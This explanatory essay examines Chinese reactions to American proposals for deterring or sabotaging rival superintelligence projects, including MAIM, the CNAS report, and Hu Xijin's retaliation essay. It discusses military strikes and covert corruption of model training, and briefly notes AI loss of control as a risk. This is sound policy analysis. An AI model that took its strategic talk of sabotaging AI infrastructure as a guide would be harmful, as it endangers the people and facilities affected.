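# Chinese responses to Western proposals for deterring or sabotaging rival superintelligence projects

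## What American writers have proposed

Since 2025, several American writers on security have argued that states should threaten, or at least prepare, to sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The sabotage they discuss ranges from covert hacking to bombing data centres, where companies train and run AI models. The writers mostly have the United States and China in mind. Chinese officials, scholars, journalists and commentators have since responded, some angrily.

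Two American texts set off most of the argument. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper that introduced "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which rivals sabotage any state's bid for sole AI dominance. In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published Jacob Stokes's report *Superpowers and AGI*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human performance across a wide range of tasks, a lower bar than superintelligence. Within ten days of the report's release, Chinese news sites were denouncing American talk of strikes on Chinese data centres.

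Some Chinese writers respond to one of these texts by name. Others respond to the reasoning behind them, such as the idea that AI resembles a nuclear weapon or that threats keep the peace, without mentioning either text. A Chinese essay against AI arms races is therefore not necessarily a reply to MAIM, even if its arguments apply to it.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran Scale AI, a supplier of training data to AI companies, at the time. Besides deterrence through MAIM, they want states to keep dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors, and to use AI to strengthen their own economies and armed forces. The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could still destroy the other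 after absorbing a first nuclear strike, so that neither gained by launching one.

The argument is that a state has reason to stop a rival from building superintelligence, even if it cannot know in advance whether the rival would be able to control it, because either outcome would put the state's survival at risk. If the rival kept control, it could outclass every other state in weapons, cyber operations and industry, perhaps by enough to neutralise their nuclear forces, and would have them at its mercy. If the rival lost control, the system would pursue ends nobody chose, with abilities nobody could match, and national borders would offer no protection. The state also has reason to act early, because it may be too late once the superintelligence exists.

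The rival's leaders can reason the same way. They know that a dash for dominance would invite sabotage before it succeeded, and if they believe the threat, they have less reason to try. Each government is both a possible racer and a possible saboteur, which is why the deterrence is called "mutual". Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang intend MAIM to restrain Washington as well as Beijing. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had urged a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Hendrycks and his colleagues argue against such a bid for monopoly, saying that Beijing would see it coming and respond.

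*Superintelligence Strategy* ranks the measures a state could take against a rival's AI project from least to most severe. The first is spying, since a government must know how far the project has got. Next are covert operations that degrade the project without revealing who is responsible, then open cyberattacks on the project or on things it depends on, then physical attacks on data centres. The most severe is wider hostilities, in which a state threatens assets unrelated to AI. The paper argues that physical attacks are probably unnecessary because lesser measures would be enough.

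The case for MAIM depends heavily on sabotage being easy. *Superintelligence Strategy* cites the "relative ease" of sabotage in its abstract and concludes that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, without any treaty or declaration. A later defence in AI Frontiers, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argues that sabotage is easy because frontier development requires billions of dollars' worth of hardware, the data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily, and most laboratories have lax security. These conditions reflect current engineering and security practices, which a government could try to change.

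MAIM also resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. Under mutual assured destruction, states threaten to punish an attack after it happens, and the system works only if nobody ever carries out the threat. Under MAIM, a state threatens to disable the project itself, and it might have to do so in peacetime, based on an intelligence estimate, against a rival that has attacked no one. Strategists call the first deterrence by punishment and the second deterrence by denial. Denial is less terrible, so a threat of it may be easier to believe, but states are also more likely to carry it out.

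*Superintelligence Strategy* also proposes ways to keep sabotage from escalating into war by accident. Governments would make the ladder of escalation explicit, so that neither side mistakes an act of sabotage for the start of a larger attack. They would improve their cyber capabilities against AI projects, so that leaders have options other than bombing. They would build large data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos, to spare civilians if the centres were attacked. The paper also calls for a distinction between destabilising projects and ordinary data centres that serve consumers. Inspections would help each side tell them apart, and the paper suggests that AI might do some of the inspecting. It also recommends controls on the smuggling of advanced chips, to keep the number of players small.

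Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang deny that they are calling for attacks. They say they are describing a dynamic that self-interested states would produce whether or not anybody wrote about it. The denial is consistent with the rest of what they write about bombing, but it is less complete as an account of the whole proposal. They also advise governments to improve their means of sabotage and to let rivals know they are ready to use them, which goes some way beyond description. A Chinese official reading the paper has reason to consider that advice as well as the disclaimer.

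Other Americans doubt that the idea would work. Wildeford and Delaney reject the parallel with nuclear deterrence in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw a different lesson from the Cold War in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, written for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. They would deter conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient, without disturbing American technical progress.

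### The CNAS report and the remarks of 3 September

Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, is deputy director of the Indo-Pacific Security Program at CNAS. His report, published on 27 August 2026, covers US-China rivalry in general, and intervention against a Chinese project is one of its many topics. He assumes, rather than forecasts, that AGI is imminent or already exists, and uses what he calls "informed speculation" to consider what the two governments would face.

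Much of the result is sceptical. Stokes finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of AI priorities but does not guide the Chinese AI community as it guides Silicon Valley, and may never do so. Whichever country built AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, at a cost that compared well with other means, and he thinks the conversion could sometimes fail. He names five routes by which AGI might shift the balance of power:

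- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- consolidated influence over the global information environment
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control, in which AI systems act against their makers' intentions
- downstream political effects

He looks for limits on each. This is somewhat at odds with talk of bombing, because the case for risking a war over AGI is weaker if AGI might bring its owner no great advantage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang can make a stronger case, since they assume superintelligence would be decisive.

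The CNAS report then divides the future into four phases. In the first, both states are pursuing AGI; in the second, one is close to achieving it; in the third, only one has it; in the fourth, both do. Stokes concedes that the phases may blur, because AGI may not arrive at a distinct moment or in a form that outsiders can observe. This would seriously complicate any plan to intervene just before a rival succeeds.

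Stokes ends with nine recommendations. The two most relevant here are that the United States conduct a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and that it prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets there first. The other seven are conventional in Washington: balance near-term and long-term AI bets, keep American resources and technology out of China's AI development, open diplomatic channels on AI with allies and with China, track the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems, counter authoritarian digital infrastructure, offer other countries an alternative compatible with democracy, and cushion the effects on society.

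*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, in which someone playing the National Security Advisor leads participants through the implications of an imagined crisis. Holding such an exercise does not commit a government to anything, but officials who rehearse an intervention learn more about how to carry one out. Stokes finds a legal and moral justification for theft in China's own alleged record of taking American intellectual property. He also admits that American intelligence has not organised itself for that kind of spying in decades, a point repeated in 华侨网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), an article on a Chinese-language site in Canada.

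Strikes come up in the body of the report, among the diplomatic, espionage, cyber and "kinetic" (physical force) measures whose feasibility Stokes wants the government to consider, but none of the nine recommendations mentions them. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, an article for the technology site Futurism, quotes him on a "laggard state" that might sabotage the leader's AGI by infiltration or cyberattack, and on the possibility that cyberattacks would not provoke large-scale retaliation. The article also quotes his statement that "Data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions." Some of the strikes he discusses would come before China had AGI. The occasion he imagines is a sudden Chinese breakthrough. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that American models lead Chinese ones by some months, but Stokes thinks such a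 breakthrough is possible and points to China's advances in robotics.

He calls the option the most dangerous one available and the most likely to end in war, according to a French news item, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*. Wilkins quotes a similar warning that bombing would cross a threshold nobody has yet crossed in relations between the two countries.

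The story spread after an online event on 3 September, a week after publication. Stokes said there that the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and other arms of the US government ought to start working out now what intelligence would justify such measures. He said that thinking through the particulars early would help policymakers work backwards from the nature of the technology, much as their predecessors had worked from the science of nuclear weapons to its consequences for policy. Although Stokes did not call for a strike, he went further than the written recommendation by asking the agencies that find and strike targets to start work now, whereas a think tank could run a scenario exercise without the military.

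News coverage mostly lost this distinction. The *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper, covered the report and the remarks in a single story. In Malaysia, The Star's headline, *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026), mentioned no measure other than strikes. In Taiwan, 三立新聞網's *陸恐先實現「通用人工智慧」 前白宮官員：美應考慮軍事打擊或技術竊取* (2026) dated the whole appeal to 3 September. Wilkins put the nuclear policy comparison next to the sentence about bombing, as though Stokes had written both. Chinese outlets worked from the same newspaper story, so Chinese commentators who condemn "the report" are often condemning a journalist's account of a report and a talk.

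In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States, setting a recent precedent for treating data centres as military targets. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. They were due to meet in Washington later in September. Stokes cites the improved prospects for AI diplomacy as a reason his subject is timely.

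### Terms from the nuclear debate

The strikes that Stokes discusses are mostly preventive. A preventive strike is meant to stop a danger that may arise later, whereas a pre-emptive strike is made against an enemy whose own attack the striker thinks is imminent. Historians usually class Israel's destruction of Egyptian airfields in June 1967 as pre-emptive, because Israel said it expected war within days. They usually class its 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor as preventive, because Iraq had no bomb and would not have had one for years. The distinction matters legally because many international lawyers accept some right to strike first against an imminent attack, but far fewer accept one against a distant danger.

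Chinese also has separate terms for prevention and pre-emption. A preventive strike is *yufangxing daji* (预防性打击), the phrase used in the article that 华侨网 carried. For pre-emption, writers use *xianfa zhiren* (先发制人), roughly "to gain the upper hand by moving first". Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang likewise call what they describe "preventive sabotage". A defender of MAIM could reply that superintelligence narrows the distinction, since a project that looks harmless one month might be decisive a few months later, but this reply depends entirely on that forecast.

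Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear power gains by striking first or by racing to build more arms. Writers distinguish crisis stability, which concerns the temptation to strike first during a confrontation, from arms-race stability, which concerns the temptation to build up forces in peacetime. Submarines that carry nuclear missiles improve crisis stability because an attacker cannot find them all, so their owner need not fire early for fear of losing them. Missile defences can weaken arms-race stability because a rival may respond by building more missiles. With AI, crisis stability depends on whether a government that sees a rival near a breakthrough would feel compelled to act before the chance passed. Arms-race stability depends on whether a standing threat of sabotage would lead governments to build fewer large AI projects, or to build as many and protect them better.

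The last term, *weishe* (威慑), is how translators render "deterrence" in Chinese, but the two words don't match exactly. In English-language strategy, deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act. The American economist Thomas Schelling coined a separate word, compellence, for forcing an opponent to act or to undo something already done. *Weishe* can cover both. Its first character suggests might and its second fear, and the compound is close in meaning to "overawe". Hence a Chinese complaint that the English word "deterrence" can sound like bullying. A listener in Beijing may hear a demand backed by force when a speaker in Washington means only that nothing will happen as long as China does not act.

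The complaint about MAIM has some substance in either language. In Schelling's terms, telling a state not to build a project is deterrence, while telling it to halt one already under way, or to admit inspectors to its data centres, is compellence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that the threat of sabotage will give states leverage for inspections.

### What a Chinese source can show

The Chinese who have answered these proposals differ a good deal in standing, and foreign coverage tends to run them together as "China".

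A government statement, such as a white paper or a Foreign Ministry spokesperson's answer, commits the state to a public position. Officials clear the wording beforehand, so it is worth noticing when a new phrase appears or an old one disappears. Such statements reveal little about contingency plans. A ministry's silence doesn't prove anything either, because ministries have no duty to answer foreign think tanks.

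The Communist Party stands above the ministries, so its journals carry weight that academic journals lack. *Qiushi*, the journal of the Party's Central Committee, prints leaders' speeches alongside essays that officials read for guidance. Arguments and worries that appear there are ones the leadership finds acceptable. But a professor's essay in *Qiushi* is not binding in the way that a speech by Xi is.

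State media range from Xinhua, the national news agency, and *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, down to city broadcasters. Propaganda officials supervise all of them but don't dictate every item. One city-level example is 看看新闻's *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), a video from Kankan News, the news service of Shanghai's state broadcaster. In it, Peng Jiahao, a researcher at an AI institute in the city, comments on the CNAS report, and the headline attributes the talk of attack to American desperation. A state broadcaster thought this fit to publish two days after Stokes spoke, but that is no evidence that a ministry agrees.

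Commercial outlets work under the same censorship but also need readers. Guancha (观察者网), a nationalist news site in Shanghai that observers usually class as commercial, responded quickly with *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), whose headline calls a US think tank's proposal to attack Chinese data centers "utterly reckless." Patriotic anger draws readers and seldom gets editors into trouble, so an angry article is weak evidence of what officials think. The version that 华侨网 published rightly notes that a think-tank report is not a decision of the US government, and the same caution applies to Americans who read Guancha for the Chinese government's position.

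It is easiest to read too much into statements by private commentators. Hu Xijin, who has a very large online following, edited *Global Times*, a tabloid owned by *People's Daily*, until 2021. When he threatened retaliation over the CNAS report, *華府智庫籲白宮「考慮軍事打擊中國1處」！中共戰狼嗆：飛彈打美國本土*, from Taiwan's 三立新聞網, identified him in its summary as a former chief editor in official media. But its headline called him a "wolf warrior" of the Chinese Communist Party, which makes him sound like a spokesman. He holds no office. He has long experience of what the authorities will tolerate, though even he can misjudge it. In 2024, nothing appeared on his accounts for about three months after he posted about the Party's economic policy. His threats show what a prominent nationalist can say in public, but they are not evidence of military planning.

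University scholars usually make the fullest arguments. A paper from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) is typical of one strand. It grants that no major power wants to fall behind in AI, but argues that AI safety should be on the agenda whenever Chinese and American leaders meet, because some of the worst risks cross borders. Chinese universities answer to the state, and some of their scholars advise ministries or take part in unofficial talks with Americans. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a particular scholar is shaping policy, explaining it to foreigners or quietly disagreeing with it. The language of publication is a clue, since scholars write papers in English for foreigners and articles in Chinese journals for colleagues and officials.

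Military writers publish in *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' newspaper, and in military academy journals. Of all these groups, they are closest to the people who would have to defend a Chinese data centre or attack an American one, and their articles show which dangers officers study and how they describe them. However, many of them write in a personal capacity, and often about what American forces are doing. If an officer urges better protection for computing facilities, one still needs budgets, regulations and construction records to show that anybody has built it.

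## The argument that a strike on data centres would be war

Hu Xijin, the former *Global Times* editor, gave the most direct Chinese response to talk of bombing data centres. Late on 4 September 2026, the day after Stokes spoke, Hu wrote that China should treat such a strike as a declaration of war and fire missiles at the United States itself. He was responding to the CNAS report, which he named. Chinese news sites had carried the story since that morning, and his account of the report is close to theirs.

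### How Chinese outlets told the story

Guancha published an article before eight o'clock, based on the *South China Morning Post*'s story and mostly relaying Stokes's words. Guancha's main charge is that he uses a technology that does not yet exist to justify attacking Chinese civilian infrastructure, which pushes technological competition close to armed conflict. It says that competition in technology is no ground for declaring war, and repeats Beijing's usual position that AI should serve people and that humans must keep control of its military uses. It also argues that merely discussing such strikes in public makes the atmosphere more hostile.

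The word "reckless" in Guancha's headline comes from William Hartung, an American arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington non-profit. He warned in the newspaper's story that strikes could start a war between two nuclear powers, and said it would be the height of recklessness to bomb data centres because of how China might or might not use them later. Quoting him lets Guancha show Chinese readers that even Americans find the idea mad. But his quoted objections concern uncertainty and escalation. Guancha added the word "civilian" itself, and its article combines the two complaints as though the critics had made both.

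The complaint that the technology is hypothetical is a good argument against any preventive strike, and it is stronger because Stokes himself doubts that outsiders could tell when AGI had arrived. In his defence, he urges governments to decide in advance what evidence would be enough to act on, which they would have to do to avoid acting on a guess.

The complaint that data centres are civilian is harder to judge. Under the law of war, a building is a lawful target if its use or intended use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. On most readings, a commercial data centre that trains chatbots would not meet that test, but one that an army rents might. A single building can hold both commercial and military work.

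Chinese accounts of what Stokes wants differ mainly in the verb they use. Guancha's opening sentence says CNAS is "openly discussing" military strikes, while its headline says the think tank is "proposing" an attack. 中华网, a commercial portal, republished the article on its military channel with "military strikes" in the headline. 看看新闻 also described a proposal to strike, and Hu went furthest, accusing CNAS of "openly advocating" strikes. On intervention, the report recommends only a scenario exercise, so "discussing" is fair, "proposing" is fair only if it refers to preparation, and "advocating" is wrong.

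Some outlets outside China exaggerated too. *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026), on the German technology site WinFuture, reported a "crazy proposal" that the United States should bomb China's AGI data centres. One of the more careful accounts in Chinese was a Taiwanese article, 愛傳媒's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項 胡錫進警告：真打就反擊美本土* (2026). It described bombing as one of several options, and also reported the scenario exercise and the recommendations to track AGI and open diplomatic channels with China.

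### Hu Xijin's essay

Hu's essay is called *若美軍事打击中国数据中心，应反击其本土目标* (2026), or "If the US strikes Chinese data centres, China should hit back at targets on its soil". It appeared in the user-uploads section of Phoenix (凤凰网), a commercial news portal. Hu, a retired journalist who still has influence online, stresses that he is writing as a private citizen. He says that Chinese officials will not speculate in public about an all-out showdown between the two countries, and that American officials have not done so either. But now that an American think tank has, he feels free to answer from outside government.

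Hu first warns readers not to dismiss Stokes as a lone fantasist. Stokes has worked in the White House and could return to government through the "revolving door". Kurt Campbell, a founder of CNAS, later became the White House's coordinator for the Indo-Pacific. Hu thinks Stokes speaks for an extreme circle that would do anything to preserve American hegemony and sees military force as its last advantage as the country's economic and technological lead shrinks.

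The revolving door exists, but that doesn't show that the people who go through it favour bombing China, and Hu names nobody besides Stokes who has raised the idea. Stokes served in a Democratic administration, so he is unlikely to return to office soon. Hu also reports that several American strategists objected to the report, though he names only Hartung. He adds that Stokes himself admits a strike could drag both countries into full-scale war. The objections and the admission are hard to reconcile with the picture of a circle that will stop at nothing.

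Hu also argues that the United States already uses force and pressure for economic ends. He says that Washington changed Venezuela's policy towards China by military means, and that Panama took canal ports away from the Hong Kong company CK Hutchison under American pressure. He argues that if such methods failed to stop China from overtaking the United States in one field after another, an "extreme military adventure" would become possible. For that to happen, he says, Washington would have to believe both that it could destroy the data centres and that China would not strike back.

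Neither Venezuela nor Panama could hit back, so they are poor evidence that Washington would attack a nuclear power, but they fit the second condition well. Governments have tended to carry out preventive strikes where they expected little retaliation, as Israel did at Osirak, and Hu's whole argument is that China must not look like such a target. He thinks Americans already know they would gain nothing from fighting over Taiwan, but he worries that many still imagine they could blockade Chinese trade around the world or make China back down in a nuclear standoff. He wants hawks like Stokes to be afraid even to think of bombing a data centre.

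Hu therefore argues that the strike should count as a declaration of war and that China should retaliate without hesitation. His first targets are American military bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific, which he says China is well able to hit. He does not think this would be enough, and says China must also hit American soil if American weapons land on its own. He puts the price of an intercontinental missile at no more than a few hundred million yuan (tens of millions of dollars), and says China can easily afford to fit one with a conventional warhead and let the American homeland "eat" a Dongfeng, a missile from China's main land-based family.

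Finally, Hu argues that China should pass 1,000 nuclear warheads as soon as it can, with all of them in service and ready for use at any time. He chooses the number for its psychological effect on Americans. The Pentagon's 2025 report on Chinese military power forecasts more than 1,000 by 2030, and Hu hopes China will get there sooner. He writes that conventional forces would matter a great deal in a showdown, but that nuclear weapons are the final card.

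This passage is weak evidence that threats against data centres are driving China's nuclear build-up. Hu used the CNAS report to repeat a demand he says he has made many times. He was already calling for 1,000 warheads in May 2020, nearly five years before the term MAIM was coined.

He denies wanting war and argues that the two countries are more likely to avoid one if China is firmer and better prepared. He quotes an old Chinese saying that only those who dare to fight can talk of peace.

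### Punishment in place of sabotage

Hu accepts deterrence but disagrees with Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang about what the threat should be and what it should protect. Under MAIM, each side threatens the other's project, whereas Hu would threaten only to punish an attack. His list of targets for retaliation includes American data centres, but only those in Asia. The essay does not discuss stopping the United States from building AGI, or whether AGI would be dangerous no matter who built it.

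If Hu's threat worked perfectly, it would undo MAIM. Washington would not dare to strike Chinese data centres, so Chinese developers would have one less reason to hold back, and nothing in the essay would restrain the Americans. Hu would presumably count this as success, since he regards the strike as the danger, but someone who fears superintelligence itself would see two countries still racing to build it with one less restraint.

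A threat to answer a conventional attack on one homeland with a conventional attack on the other is easier to believe than a threat of nuclear war over a computing facility. Americans have reasoned in a similar way about their own facilities. After Iran struck Amazon's data centres in the Gulf, *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, called for a US deterrence policy that protects data as well as life and health. According to the article, the strikes did moderate damage but caused extensive disruption, from banking to consumer services.

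Whether the punishment would be heavy enough is less clear. One conventional warhead might wreck a building. A government that believed a rival's superintelligence would put its survival at risk, as *Superintelligence Strategy* assumes, might accept that price. Kim and Colby (2023), in *No Sanctuary*, a study of the Chinese military threat to American territory, take the danger more seriously. They argue that without adequate preparation even a small strike, if China aimed it well, could be devastating and could damage the country's ability to wage war. Elbridge Colby became the Pentagon's head of policy in 2025, so at least one senior American official had already thought hard about the kind of attack Hu describes. (Colby had earlier worked at CNAS, which rather helps Hu's point about the revolving door.)

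Hu does not address a problem with the target list. American data centres in the Asia-Pacific are in countries such as Japan, Singapore and Australia, so a missile strike on one would be an attack on the host country. Many of them also serve ordinary businesses. If bombing a commercial data centre in China is an attack on civilian infrastructure, as Guancha holds, then so is bombing one in Singapore. Retaliation would not legally justify such a strike, because China has been a party since 1983 to the treaty that forbids reprisals against civilian property.

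Hu's position also weakens his argument. By his own account, Washington might strike if it judged that China would not retaliate, and a retired editor can do little to change that judgement. The Foreign Ministry's tone is quite different. In March 2025, American intelligence agencies reported that China could hit outlying US territory in the western Pacific with conventional weapons. According to *中方批驳美国《年度威胁评估》* (*Global Times*, 2025), ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded that to someone holding a hammer everything looks like a nail, and told the Americans to stop playing up a "China threat". Hu wants Americans to feel threatened, but officials deny that China is a threat and so do not reinforce his warning. Their silence about what they would do after a strike can still help deter one, because it leaves Washington unsure.

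### A conventional warhead on an intercontinental missile

China may not need to convert a nuclear missile, as Hu suggests. The Pentagon's 2025 report lists the DF-27, a conventionally armed intercontinental missile that can reach part of the continental United States. Erickson (2025), in *Key Pentagon China Military Power Report Reveal*, identifies this as one of the report's main disclosures. The capability Hu boasts of therefore seems to exist, at least in part.

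If China fired a missile at an American data centre, American satellites would detect the heat of the launch within a minute or so, and radars would then estimate where the missile was going to land. Neither system can identify the type of warhead. The president would have perhaps half an hour to decide whether the attack was nuclear, based on the number of missiles, their direction and whatever Beijing had said. The United States faced the same problem in reverse in the 2000s, when the Pentagon wanted to put conventional warheads on some of its Trident submarine missiles. Congress refused to fund the plan, largely for fear that Russia would mistake a launch for a nuclear attack.

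A single missile would probably not bring a nuclear reply. It could not disarm a country that keeps nuclear missiles on hidden submarines, so the president could wait to see what it did. Beijing could also announce that the warhead was conventional, though Washington might have little reason to believe it an hour into a war. The risk would grow with the number of missiles and depend on where they were heading. Hu names no targets in the United States. If he wants China to retaliate against American data centres, one possible target is the world's largest cluster, in northern Virginia, less than an hour's drive from the White House. A missile aimed there would look much like one aimed at the capital on radar.

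His two demands also conflict. The more nuclear warheads China keeps ready to fire, the harder it is for an American officer to assume that the first missile is conventional. Converting a nuclear missile to carry a conventional warhead would make the confusion worse. A missile type that only ever carried conventional warheads would reduce it, provided that American intelligence could recognise the missile from its launch site or flight and trusted that China had not put nuclear warheads on some of them.

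### Sabotage without bombs

Hu's whole argument depends on the attack being a military strike, which nobody could miss. The American proposals rely more on hacking and covert sabotage, neither of which Hu mentions.

If an intruder quietly corrupted the training of a Chinese model, so that months of work produced a poor system, the engineers might take it for an ordinary failure. If they suspected sabotage, they might need weeks to trace it and might never have evidence good enough to publish. China would not fire a missile at the United States over sabotage that killed no one and burned no buildings, and Washington would know that. The obvious precedent is Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant around 2010. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, but Iran did not treat it as the start of a war.

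Hu's threat could make such operations more attractive. Cold War strategists noticed that when both sides fear a large war, each may feel safer starting small fights, a pattern they called the stability-instability paradox. If the threat deters a rival from bombing a data centre, the rival has more reason to hack it instead. China could threaten to answer hacking with hacking, or make its laboratories harder to break into, but Hu suggests neither.

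A cyberattack that set a data centre on fire or cut power to a city might resemble bombing closely enough for China to respond in the same way. But Hu draws the line at military force, so a saboteur who read him would learn roughly how far it was safe to go.

### Other Chinese voices

Hu hoped that Chinese think tanks would publish policy proposals to match those of CNAS. Such proposals are hard to find, although much Chinese policy advice goes to officials in internal reports that outsiders never see. Chinese scholars do know the ideas. In June, CISS (2026), the Tsinghua centre, summarised a RAND paper by Philip Root in its digest of foreign research. Root, who once ran an office at DARPA, models the AGI race between China and the United States as a game played in several stages. He finds that mutual cooperation would bring the greatest advantage, but that MAIM dominates because each side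 has reason to damage the other's AI. This might change only if the two countries recognised that misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology could destroy them both. The digest reports his argument, including the part about MAIM, without comment.

Scholars may also have had a reason to keep quiet in September. The two governments were preparing to hold their first formal talks on AI safety in the middle of the month, according to a Reuters report cited by 愛傳媒, ahead of a Trump-Xi meeting planned for the 24th. An institute that advises ministries had little to gain from publishing a list of American targets at that time.

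Open criticism of Hu's essay is also hard to find, but his readers did not necessarily agree with him. Anyone who urged restraint in response to American talk of bombing would risk a lot of nationalist abuse, and many specialists would not think a retired editor's post worth rebutting. Some other reactions were milder. Guancha condemned the idea without calling for retaliation, and Peng Jiahao objected on 看看新闻 that AGI is not a weapon.

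## The argument that AI is not like a nuclear weapon

Chinese scholars had made a longer, academic version of Peng Jiahao's point that AGI is not a weapon before Stokes published his report. They think Westerners keep viewing AI through the history of the atomic bomb, and that this leads to bad policy. The sabotage proposals draw on the same history, and the name MAIM is modeled on MAD, the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

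Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025) make the fullest case that AI is not like a nuclear weapon, in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (roughly, "Getting past the trap of the nuclear analogy"). Both teach at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and they published in Chinese in a Peking University journal, so they were writing mainly for colleagues and officials.

Su and Jia are responding to people who wanted to control AI, none of whom proposed sabotage. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, argued in 2023 that society should restrict the spread of the most capable AI much as it restricts nuclear technology. In July 2023, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. That October, Henry Kissinger and the Harvard scholar Graham Allison wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that nuclear arms control held lessons for preventing an AI arms race.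 Su and Jia say that Guterres borrowed from Kissinger and Allison, which can't be right, because he spoke three months before their essay came out. Su and Jia also overstate Kissinger and Allison's attachment to the comparison, since the essay said that the differences between AI and nuclear weapons mattered at least as much as the similarities.

The article never mentions MAIM or sabotage. Its footnotes show that Su and Jia were still consulting web pages on 30 April 2025, several weeks after Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang published. They may have known of the idea and thought it irrelevant, or the article may have been too far along to change. The word "superintelligence" appears once, where they advise experts not to let it crowd out more immediate problems when speaking to the public. Su and Jia are therefore answering the reasoning behind the sabotage proposals rather than the proposals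 themselves, and applying their argument to MAIM requires some steps that they did not supply.

### How the two technologies differ

Su and Jia begin by granting that AI resembles nuclear technology. Both have civilian and military uses, could shift the balance of power, and could cause disasters that would be hard to undo. They trace the comparison to a theory in international relations that a country rises by being the first to master the leading technology of its age, as Britain did with steam-driven textiles and Germany with chemicals.

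Chinese critics of the nuclear comparison cite Jeffrey Ding, an American political scientist who argues that a technology changes the balance of power only as it spreads through an economy. Electrification took about fifty years to raise productivity. By this reasoning, a country could invent a crucial technology and still lose out to another country that used it better.

Su and Jia first distinguish AI from nuclear technology by how it spreads. In 1977 Denis Hayes, who had organised the first Earth Day, argued that nuclear power needs a strong central authority because its free spread would do irreparable harm, whereas loosely organised users can manage solar power themselves. Su and Jia group AI with solar power. Nuclear technology came out of secret laboratories and has few uses, while AI developers build on one another's open code. Nobody can list the uses of AI in advance, so it has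 little value until many people have tried it on their own problems.

The second difference is in how well the risk is understood. With nuclear weapons, a regulator knows what the danger is but may not know who has the material, which Su and Jia call information asymmetry. They describe AI as a case of "common ignorance" (共同无知), because neither the regulator nor the developer can predict what will go wrong or where. They add that the nuclear powers could compete with each other and still agree that nobody else should get the bomb, whereas AI rivals compete in many fields at once and have no comparable agreement.

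This is the article's most damaging objection to MAIM. A deterrent threat needs a line that both sides can recognise, and a nuclear test is easy to recognise. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to distinguish destabilising projects from ordinary data centres, which assumes that such a line exists or that someone could draw one. The European Union's AI Act makes a start by presuming that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. But developers keep finding ways to get more out of each operation, so any fixed threshold goes out of date.

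Shared ignorance about what AI will do may also make a government more inclined to stop a rival's system. *Superintelligence Strategy* relies on this reasoning when it says a state should fear a rival's loss of control as much as its success.

The third difference Su and Jia identify is in how governments can manage the two technologies. They describe nuclear control as a single, centralised system built to prevent proliferation, whereas the European Union, the United States, Britain and China each have their own rules for AI and their own tools, from audits to "regulatory sandboxes" in which companies test products under supervision. They see little reason to expect these systems to converge. This description is fair, and it is discouraging for anyone who hopes, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do, that MAIM's threats will lead to mutual inspections. But it does not show that a patchwork of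 rules is adequate. Nuclear control was also a patchwork until the late 1960s, when governments decided that the danger justified something stricter.

### The "disruptive technology" and Cold War errors

Su and Jia attribute the comparison's popularity to two errors. One is to put AI and nuclear weapons in a single class of "disruptive technology". They argue that the two are alike mainly in standing out from the other technologies of their own time. The tallest children in two schools may have nothing else in common, and may not even be the same height. Su and Jia cite scholars of nuclear strategy who see the bomb as a rare case of a technology that transforms world politics almost regardless of how states choose to use it.

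They think treating AI like a nuclear weapon is a mistake with harmful practical effects. Once officials see AI as a kind of bomb, it becomes a national security matter. Research in that area tends to become secret, which would cut AI off from the open exchange that helped it develop. Treating AI this way also draws money and attention away from other fields. They worry that a country fixated on AI could miss the next important field, since hardly anyone foresaw how important AI would become.

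The other error is to treat the rivalry between China and the United States as a second Cold War. The Soviet and American economies had few ties, and the two governments treated a gain for one as a loss for the other. China and the United States depend on each other's trade and supply chains, and other countries have more influence than they did then. Nuclear weapons were also easier to control during the Cold War because uranium and plutonium are scarce, the plants that process them are hard to hide, and the two blocs had little contact. Su and Jia say that algorithms, data and computing power are much harder to restrict.

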